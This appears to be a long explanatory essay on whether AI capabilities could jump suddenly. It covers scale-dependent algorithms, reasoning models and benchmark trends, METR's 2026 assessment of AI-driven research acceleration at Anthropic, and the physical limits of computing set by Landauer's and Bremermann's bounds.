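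An algorithm like this is scale-dependent, because its advantage grows with the amount of computation. The researchers found another example in the balance between model size and training data. Developers had followed a rule that put too much of any extra computation into larger models and too little into more data. The corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, made almost no difference in small training runs, but its benefit grew with the size of the run.

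Gundlach and colleagues then tested many smaller changes. Most improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. To estimate the effect on the much larger models of 2023, they extended the trends to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Their revised figures replace the 6,930-fold total from an earlier version of the paper.

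| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

The first two rows account for 88 percent of the doublings, but this is weaker evidence than it appears that a single algorithm can produce most of the progress, because the gain from the transformer grew over time. The gain was a factor of about 77 in 2017, and it reached the hundreds by 2023 only because companies had spent six years building larger training runs, with the computation in notable models growing about fourfold a year.

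The gain from the transformer would have been more sudden if nobody had invented it until 2023 and a company had then immediately used it in a training run of that size. A 352-fold gain would have arrived in one step, equal to more than five years of progress at the usual estimate of one doubling every eight months. A scale-dependent algorithm can therefore cause a larger jump the later somebody discovers it.

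An algorithm with a very large advantage would also be harder to miss. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a world that reached 2026 without the transformer. Even a badly built transformer would then be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers would soon notice it. The more dangerous case, which Gundlach and colleagues consider possible, is an algorithm that does worse than existing methods in small tests and overtakes them only in very large runs. Researchers would normally reject such an algorithm early, and the first company to try it at full scale could get a large gain with little warning.

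The same findings make steady progress on a fixed stock of chips look less likely. Using figures from the earlier version of the paper, Forethought compared the growth in efficiency from 2017 to 2025 with what it would have been if every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The total gain falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all the remaining gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, a one-time change. But Forethought argues that larger training runs might open up useful algorithms that nobody could have tested before. If developers stopped adding chips after reaching 10^32 FLOP, they might have more left to discover than they do now.

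These estimates depend on a long extrapolation from small models. Gundlach and colleagues note that the total is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, which few people have studied. Better tuning could narrow the gap. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the same period, and better data and small changes that they didn't test could contribute to the difference. On the other hand, they assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, give the same twofold benefit at every scale, but other studies cited by Forethought found larger gains that increase with scale.

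None of this tests Byrnes's scenario directly, because his algorithm would need very little computation. In a 2026 addition to the essay, Byrnes argues that any long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their reliance on large amounts of data and computation, and that it is therefore weak evidence about a brain-like system.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result, which makes the models more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. Forethought thinks this method probably caused the largest single leap in AI performance of recent years.

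Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training computation. That equals a little over two years of algorithmic progress at the usual pace. Reasoning models also cost much more to run. A single multiplier doesn't describe the change very well, because the new abilities were concentrated in particular areas. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that reinforcement learning brought advanced mathematics and programming within reach, which had been far beyond GPT-3 and GPT-4.

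Reinforcement learning was not new when it started to work on language models. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) explains that it started to work partly because the models had become good enough to solve some of the problems by chance. A model needs some successes to learn from. Small models also gain much less from this training. A familiar method can therefore produce a fast gain once the system it works on passes a threshold, even though that system has improved gradually.

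Christiano's argument partly holds, because weaker language models had already been useful for years. But developers couldn't tell from this exactly when reinforcement learning would begin to produce results. Reinforcement learning also undermines Byrnes's claim that human knowledge naturally limits language models, because a model can learn from solutions that no human wrote when a computer can check the answers.

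### Many small ideas and better data

Another reason to doubt that one algorithm could do so much is Hanson's view that progress comes from many small ideas and from accumulated content. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of better designs and better training text on language models. They took a published model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

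Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times the computation, while replacing the design had the same effect as using 3.7 times. The two improvements were mostly independent, so better text helped even with the older design. Hanson would expect this, but the comparison started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the most important change in design.

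Patel and Han also warn that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text without losing what they learn from good text. Many design changes were valuable because they made larger training runs possible, and tests on small models don't measure this benefit.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, combined several improvements. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes the saving to a more compact way of handling attention, a mixture of experts, and less precise arithmetic. The changes that helped most were again the ones that work best at scale.

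Progress since 2019 therefore fits Hanson's account fairly well, while the change from LSTMs to transformers fits Yudkowsky's better. But progress through many small ideas could still be fast. Patel and Han credit the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data by training models and comparing them. If AI could run thousands of such tests, small gains might add up quickly.

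### How much room software has left

A new algorithm can bring a large jump only if current software is far from the best possible. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that software could become about 13 orders of magnitude more efficient. They call their work a rough research note, and it gives a more detailed version of the calculation behind Forethought's round figure of 12 orders of magnitude.

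One argument for such a jump starts from the difference between the 10^24 FLOP a person uses in a lifetime of learning and the 10^29 FLOP used to train a future model, a gap of five orders of magnitude. The second figure assumes that training compute will grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If that model could do what a person can, software as efficient as the brain would close the gap.

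AI could learn more efficiently than the human brain does. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them very little, so a system with better data could learn more from the same amount of computation. Its algorithms could also be better than the brain's, since natural selection had no foresight and had to work within biological constraints. Davidson and colleagues estimate that these improvements would add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

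The starting gap of five orders of magnitude depends heavily on the projected training run. If developers could match a person with only 10^27 FLOP, the gap would be three orders of magnitude, and the midpoint would fall to 11. The figure for the brain is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much computation a neuron's activity is equivalent to. A lifetime of learning also doesn't include the evolution that produced the brain's learning algorithm. Researchers would have to discover an equally good algorithm to get the same efficiency.

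The 4 to 12 orders of magnitude in efficiency beyond the brain are the weakest part of the estimate. They make up most of the total, span a factor of 100 million, and come from work that Davidson had not yet published. No existing system shows that such efficiency is possible. Algorithms whose gains depend on scale also complicate the estimate. If an algorithm makes training twice as efficient in a small run and a thousand times as efficient in a large one, no single number can describe how much software can improve.

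The estimate also gives no timescale for the improvements. At one doubling every eight months, 13 orders of magnitude would take about 29 years. Byrnes expects much of that gain to come at once. His guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP for a human-level system is more than six orders of magnitude below the note's 10^29, so if both figures were right, one idea would cover about half of the 13. The transformer's 352-fold gain, about two and a half orders of magnitude, took six years of larger training runs to achieve.

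## Has AI progress jumped so far?

The transformer's gains took years of larger training runs to appear, and most technologies also improve gradually. AI Impacts looked for exceptions in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of nearly 40 historical trends in technology, including the height of buildings, the speed of travel across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. Its researchers extended each earlier trend and counted a new record as a discontinuity if the trend would have taken ten years or more to reach it, and as a large discontinuity if it would have taken more than a hundred. They found ten events that were clearly large discontinuities and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

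Nuclear weapons are the best-known of the ten. They released so much more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives that the same gain would have taken several thousand years at the previous rate of progress. Other large discontinuities had much less effect on the world. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, cut the time to send a short message from days to hours, but it failed within weeks. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched the same year, was far larger than any earlier ship but lost money for its owners.

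The researchers found cases partly by asking people to suggest them, so their sample probably contains more jumps than a random set of technologies would. They found no discontinuity in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, where the largest jump equaled about four years of progress. They did not count AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current period of AI in 2012, as a discontinuity either, though they had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison.

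### Scores that rise faster than ability

A test score can jump because of how the test is scored. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed dozens of tasks that small language models failed almost completely and larger ones could suddenly do. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

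Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has five digits. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its chance of getting all five right goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. Progress looks steady if we count correct digits, but the ability seems to appear from almost nothing if we count only perfect answers. The jump is still real for someone who needs the sum, because they can't use an answer with only four correct digits.

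The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to measure the underlying ability. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes it as a combination of 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(-slope × (ability - difficulty)))

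A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.4, a gain of 11 points in ability raises the score from 10 to 90 percent. The index can compare models from different years that have no useful test in common, because other models and benchmarks link them. Its main weakness is that a single number can hide a jump in one kind of task, such as the gain in mathematics from reasoning models.

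In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score on the index grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Even at that constant rate, models would cross most of the range of the benchmark above in nine months. The trend has been steady since. The best score rose from 150 when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

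METR's time horizon has also grown faster since 2024, by about tenfold a year compared with threefold before, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computation. Developers could increase that spending very quickly while it was small, but they can't keep up that pace for long.

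Raw percentages can misleadingly suggest a sharp acceleration, as they do for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules, and people can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5 percent at first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in late July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September. The top score rose 30 points in four months and another 32 in six weeks, but the ratio of the percentage scored to the percentage missed roughly tripled every month in both periods. Under Epoch's formula, ability that rises at a constant rate would give the same pattern, though three results from two companies are too few to establish that the rate was constant.

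On the same day, the Foundation also measured Astra at 99.9 percent, as it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The two tests used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the games to a model and carries out its moves. The lower score came from the standard harness, which the Foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps available while it works.

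Comparing the 99.9 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent would therefore credit the new model with a gain that came partly from its harness. The higher score still matters, because the model can do things with this harness that it cannot do with the standard one. Developers can also change a harness without training anything, so a model that people have already tested can improve overnight. Finding out how much of the gain was new in September would require giving the older models an equally good harness.

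### The trend break at Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a jump in ability during 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The company did not release it to the public, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had followed a straight line until Mythos Preview. That version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

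The article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. An eight-point gain had previously taken about six months. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the models before a break point and another to those after it, and tried two break points.

| Where the trend breaks | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
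|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The two later lines each rise about 11 points to reach Mythos Preview, the first over four and a half months and the second over two. The ratios therefore differ almost entirely because of the assumed starting date of the faster trend, and Anthropic had too few models after either date to tell which date was right.

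The choice of break greatly affects any forecast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* starts from a time horizon that doubles every three months, or 16-fold growth in a year. If the horizon sped up by the same ratio as the index, it would grow about 170-fold in a year with the earlier break and more than 100,000-fold with the later one. The article also considers an intermediate case in which the horizon doubles every month. AI could then complete tasks that take a person more than five years of full-time work by the end of 2026. Its author considered this unlikely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

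Todd estimated from the index that Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of around 40 hours, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87. METR's tests couldn't show which was closer. The longest task in METR's suite takes a person 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it could only put the horizon at 16 hours or more.

Anthropic announced its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored close to the old trend line. So neither of the steeper lines fit everything Anthropic was producing. Progress may still have accelerated, since Opus 4.7 belonged to a cheaper class of models and its developers had little time to benefit from Mythos Preview.

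Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It kept the details secret. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up with competitors, or an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can't keep increasing the size of its models that quickly, so an unusually large training run would make some progress arrive earlier without speeding up later progress.

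Todd also reported outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's index. But a commenter on his article pointed out that these estimates converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so they weren't an independent test. They still allow a comparison with other companies' models, which is useful because a company that had fallen behind can jump relative to its own earlier models without moving the whole field above its trend.

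AI speeding up research was a weaker explanation at the time. In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI. Ryan Greenblatt thought the true figure was closer to 1.6. Todd calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Much better evidence arrived in the autumn, though most of it is still secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys, and figures for its spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with important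 Anthropic employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data that it considered too sensitive.

On Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR's figure is very close to Anthropic's April estimate of 1.86, which split the trend at Opus 4.5, so the later models support the less steep of Anthropic's two trend lines.

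Outsiders couldn't have seen this as clearly. On his Substack, thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains that a chart of released models could still show one step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic had also trained several models it had not released, and their scores make the steeper trend much harder to dismiss. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic completed training runs for three of them between July and October. Including these newer models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

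METR's overall judgment is less precise than the statistical result. Most of the staff on the project believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Progress that took a year at the earlier pace would take about nine months at 1.3 times that pace and four months at 3 times. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR is less certain about messier work.

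METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for around 80 percent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would still be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim that people made the advances behind Mythos Preview.

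AI still contributed mostly by assisting researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

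In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample, framing and answer categories.

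The polls may also indicate how much computation limits research. In April, Anthropic estimated that AI would need to make its researchers about 40 times as productive before overall progress doubled, because research also depends on computation. If progress has now doubled with researchers at most 12 times as productive, computation may be holding research back less than the company assumed. But the polls are too unreliable to establish this, and some of the speedup has other causes.

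METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress within the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a serious limit in the supply of better algorithms, computation for training or experiments, or data. The finding about computation is relevant to the argument that scarce chips would prevent a software intelligence explosion. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident that its latest view is right. Outsiders can't check that view because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

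Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on missing evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

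METR gives several reasons why its estimate could be too high. It may have attributed too little of the progress to causes other than AI, and the index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates appeared to rise further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice. Progress could speed up again if AI takes over more research tasks.

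The result contradicted what informed people had expected, which makes it less likely that METR's finding came from confirmation bias. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on computation. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Anthropic's documents give some further support. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company considered it plausible that the speedup was more than twofold. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. An Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown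 calls, research group says*, quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

### A step, an acceleration or neither

None of these advances is a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Mythos Preview achieved six to nine months of progress in two months, which put it four to seven months ahead of the trend. Reasoning models were equivalent to a little over two years of algorithmic progress. At the current rate, a ten-year discontinuity on Epoch's index would be a jump of about 150 points, more than three times the total rise from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-6 Astra.

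AI Impacts' standard of ten years of progress at once is too strict to be the only test of a sudden jump in AI. Ten years is a short time in the history of bridges, but language models went from writing unreliable paragraphs to doing much of a programmer's work in less than that. AI Impacts would not count a model that arrived two years ahead of the trend as a discontinuity, even though it could surprise everyone who had to prepare for it.

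The evidence for an acceleration is stronger. On Epoch's index, progress across the field sped up in 2024 and then continued at a steady rate. Progress at Anthropic probably sped up again from late 2025. Both findings can be true because Epoch's index doesn't include unreleased models and Anthropic could have been catching up with its competitors. The two indexes may also emphasize different abilities. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and other multi-step work, while Epoch's depends more on difficult mathematics at the top of its range.

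METR's comparison uses one rate of progress before October 2025 and another after it, so it could reflect either a single lasting speedup or a rate that is still rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own policy threshold for dramatic acceleration. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but a single doubling of the rate can't establish that it does.

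Progress has probably accelerated at Anthropic, but the evidence so far shows no clear jump in underlying ability. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis, and scores from its next few models would help show whether the rate of progress is still rising. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and comparable data from OpenAI and Google would show whether progress is accelerating there too.

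## How far are today's chips from the physical limits of computing?

According to METR, faster growth in training computation did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Better hardware could still cause a jump later, and its possible size depends partly on how far today's chips are from the physical limits of computing. A computer that discards information has to release some heat, however well engineers design it. A computer's energy also limits its speed. Heat is by far the tighter limit, since any known kind of chip would melt long before it approached that speed limit.

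### The cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information always produces heat. The smallest possible amount is the Landauer limit:

Heat released per erased bit = kT ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), and ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

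The formula follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy never falls. A system that could be in any of W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, so a memory cell that is equally likely to contain 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting the cell to 1, whatever it contained before, leaves only one possible state and reduces its entropy to k ln 1, or zero. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means that at least kT ln 2 of heat is released into them.

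Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains this more intuitively. The laws of motion never turn two different states into the same one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into another memory cell, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, nobody can recover it, and that motion is heat.

The same reasoning applies to most steps in a calculation. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a chip, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information and must release heat.

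The amounts are so small that nobody tested the principle for about fifty years. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues tested it in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), using a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide, floating in water. A laser that switched rapidly between two points created two traps. The bead represented 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead to the right and raised the barrier again, which should leave the bead on the right wherever it had started. They filmed the bead and calculated the heat from its movement and the force on it.

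They typically averaged over more than 600 cycles. As they lengthened the cycles to about 40 seconds, the average heat fell towards the Landauer limit but not below it. Single cycles sometimes released less than the limit because of random knocks from water molecules. For long cycles, the heat above the limit was inversely proportional to the cycle time, so doubling the time halved that excess. Chips face a similar trade-off between speed and heat, but they wouldn't need 40-second cycles because electrons in a chip settle much faster than a bead in water.

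The bead ended up in the wrong trap in at least 5 percent of cycles, and incomplete erasure requires less heat. At a 90 percent success rate, the minimum heat is 53 percent of kT ln 2. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains that the researchers didn't have full control over the shape of the traps. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) reports a later experiment that used feedback-controlled forces instead of laser traps. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) says that others have tested the principle on a single atom, and argues that the principle follows so directly from well-established physics that it hardly needed testing.

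Running a computer colder lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but saves no energy overall in a warm room. At 3 kelvin, the minimum is a hundredth of what it is at 300 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator, though, would use 99 times as much energy as the erasure to pump the heat into a 300-kelvin room, so the total would be the same as erasing the bit at room temperature.

### From erased bits to FLOP per joule

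One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits at room temperature. Davidson and colleagues convert this into a limit on computation by assuming that each operation erases ten bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and outputs one, so it loses eight bits, and they allow two more for intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. In early 2025, they estimated that the best chips achieved about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room to improve by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

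That figure for chips is still about right. NVIDIA's newest AI chip, Rubin, can do up to 17.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives an unofficial power draw of 2.3 kilowatts, which works out to 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of these chips give 7 × 10^12 FLOP/J, so the unofficial figure can't be far wrong. These calculations all use peak rates, and real training runs achieve less.

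The table also includes the H100, the company's leading chip of 2022, with its efficiency taken from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The table is based on the assumption that the number of erased bits is proportional to the length of the numbers, so an operation on 4-bit numbers erases five bits and one on 16-bit numbers erases twenty.

| Chip and length of numbers | FLOP/J | Ceiling in FLOP/J | Possible gain |
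|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 11 million |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 9 million |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 7.6 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^19 | 4 million |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^19 | 4 million |

Rubin does nearly nine times as many operations per joule with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers, it is only about a quarter more efficient than a chip from four years earlier, though this may be partly because it was designed for shorter numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds little or no room to shorten numbers further, now that the usual formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Shorter numbers also don't bring a chip much closer to the physical limit, because each operation erases fewer bits, which raises the maximum number of operations per joule.

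Ten erasures per operation is a generous assumption. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by long multiplication takes 64 one-bit multiplications, or ANDs, before any addition. A circuit that lost information at each of those steps would erase far more than ten bits. If the minimum for a practical circuit were 100 erasures, the ceiling would fall to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/J and the possible gain to a factor of about 400,000.

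A single switch in a chip is much closer to the limit than these figures suggest. Bérut and colleagues wrote in 2012 that silicon circuits used about 1,000 times the Landauer limit for each logic operation. But at 10^13 FLOP/J, a whole FLOP uses about 35 million times the limit for one bit, because it requires many logic operations and the chip also uses energy to move numbers to and from memory. Much of the possible gain would therefore have to come from taking fewer steps and moving less data, as well as from better switches.

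Chips also use extra energy to avoid errors. In the bead experiment, the barrier between the traps was about eight times the thermal energy kT, so random motion would carry the bead across about once every 3,000 seconds. That is good enough for one bit, but a chip contains billions of them and has to run for years. Lloyd notes that ordinary computers use huge numbers of electrons to store each bit, which makes the computers reliable and easier to manufacture.

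Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient. The remaining factor of about 20,000 would require another kind of device, and the physical limit does not show how soon anyone could build one. Training a model with 10^29 FLOP in the 100-megawatt data centre would take about four and a half years at the peak 8-bit rate. At the Landauer ceiling, the same electricity supply could power the run in about half a minute.

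### Computing without erasing

Landauer's argument shows that only operations that lose information must release a minimum amount of heat. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be worked out from its output, and in principle it need not release any heat. The mathematician John von Neumann was therefore wrong when he speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

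Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps. One way is to build the computer from Toffoli gates, which take in three bits and put out three. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. The gate loses no information, because applying it a second time restores the original three bits.

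A reversible computer accumulates intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat it had avoided. Bennett solved this by copying the final answer and then running the calculation backwards, which returns all the other bits to their starting values. This takes about twice as many steps but leaves nothing to erase except the answer.

Small-scale experiments support the idea. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes a test in which researchers moved electric charge slowly through a resistor. When the transfer erased no information, it could lose much less energy than kT ln 2. By the time Lloyd wrote in 2000, engineers had also built electronic circuits with reversible logic that released considerably less heat than conventional ones.

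Reversible chips could therefore exceed the ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, but nobody knows by how much. A real machine makes errors, and correcting each one erases information about what went wrong, which dissipates the usual kT ln 2 of energy per bit. The machine would also have to run slowly to waste little energy, so it would need more hardware to do the same work in the same time.

### The greatest possible speed

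Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, looked for a limit that would apply to every computer, whatever its design. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, started from Einstein's equation E = mc², which gives the total energy in a computer of mass m, including its power supply. To communicate a bit, one part of the computer has to send a signal and another has to detect it. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a measurement that lasts a time t can't distinguish energies that differ by less than about h/t, where h is Planck's constant. So the computer can divide its energy into at most mc²t/h distinguishable portions. Each portion can be present or absent, which represents one bit. Dividing by the time t gives the Bremermann limit:

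Greatest rate = mc²/h = 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram

Bremermann rounded the figure up to 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram and called it a conjecture. Landauer was scornful of arguments like this, saying that anyone can write such a formula on a napkin, but "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins" (quoted in Sandberg, 1999, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*).

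The main objection was that Bremermann had misunderstood the uncertainty principle, which limits how quickly a system can change into a reliably distinguishable state, not how quickly its energy can be measured. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a more rigorous limit of this kind. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs at least h/(4E) seconds to make such a change, so it can make at most 4E/h changes per second. The maximum is half that if the system has to pass through a long sequence of different states instead of switching between two.

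Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the ultimate laptop. If all its mass were available as energy, it could do 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This is exactly four times Bremermann's figure, although Lloyd counts operations while Bremermann counts bits sent from one part of the machine to another. Dividing the work among more circuits wouldn't raise the total, because each would have less energy and so work more slowly.

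Such a machine could not be a chip, because nearly all the energy in a chip is in the mass of its particles and only a minute fraction is used for computing. To use all of it, the machine would have to turn its matter into radiation. Lloyd calculates that the machine would then have a temperature of roughly 600 million kelvin, and he compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He doesn't think anyone is likely to package or control it.

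The strength of its chemical bonds limits how fast a solid computer can switch. Sandberg puts the limit for molecular parts at about 10^15 changes of state per second. At that rate, Planck's constant divided by the switching time is 6.6 × 10^-19 joules, slightly more than the energy of a bond in diamond, so faster switching would start to break the computer apart. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and changed it 10^15 times a second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude fewer than the ultimate laptop.

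### Why heat comes first

The two limits can be combined by asking what would happen if a kilogram of computer erased bits at Bremermann's rate. At room temperature, it would have to release

1.4 × 10^50 bits per second × 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit ≈ 4 × 10^29 watts

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, so this small computer would release as much heat as a thousand Suns. Even the solid machine, at 10^40 operations per second, would release about 3 × 10^19 watts if each operation erased one bit, which is well over a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

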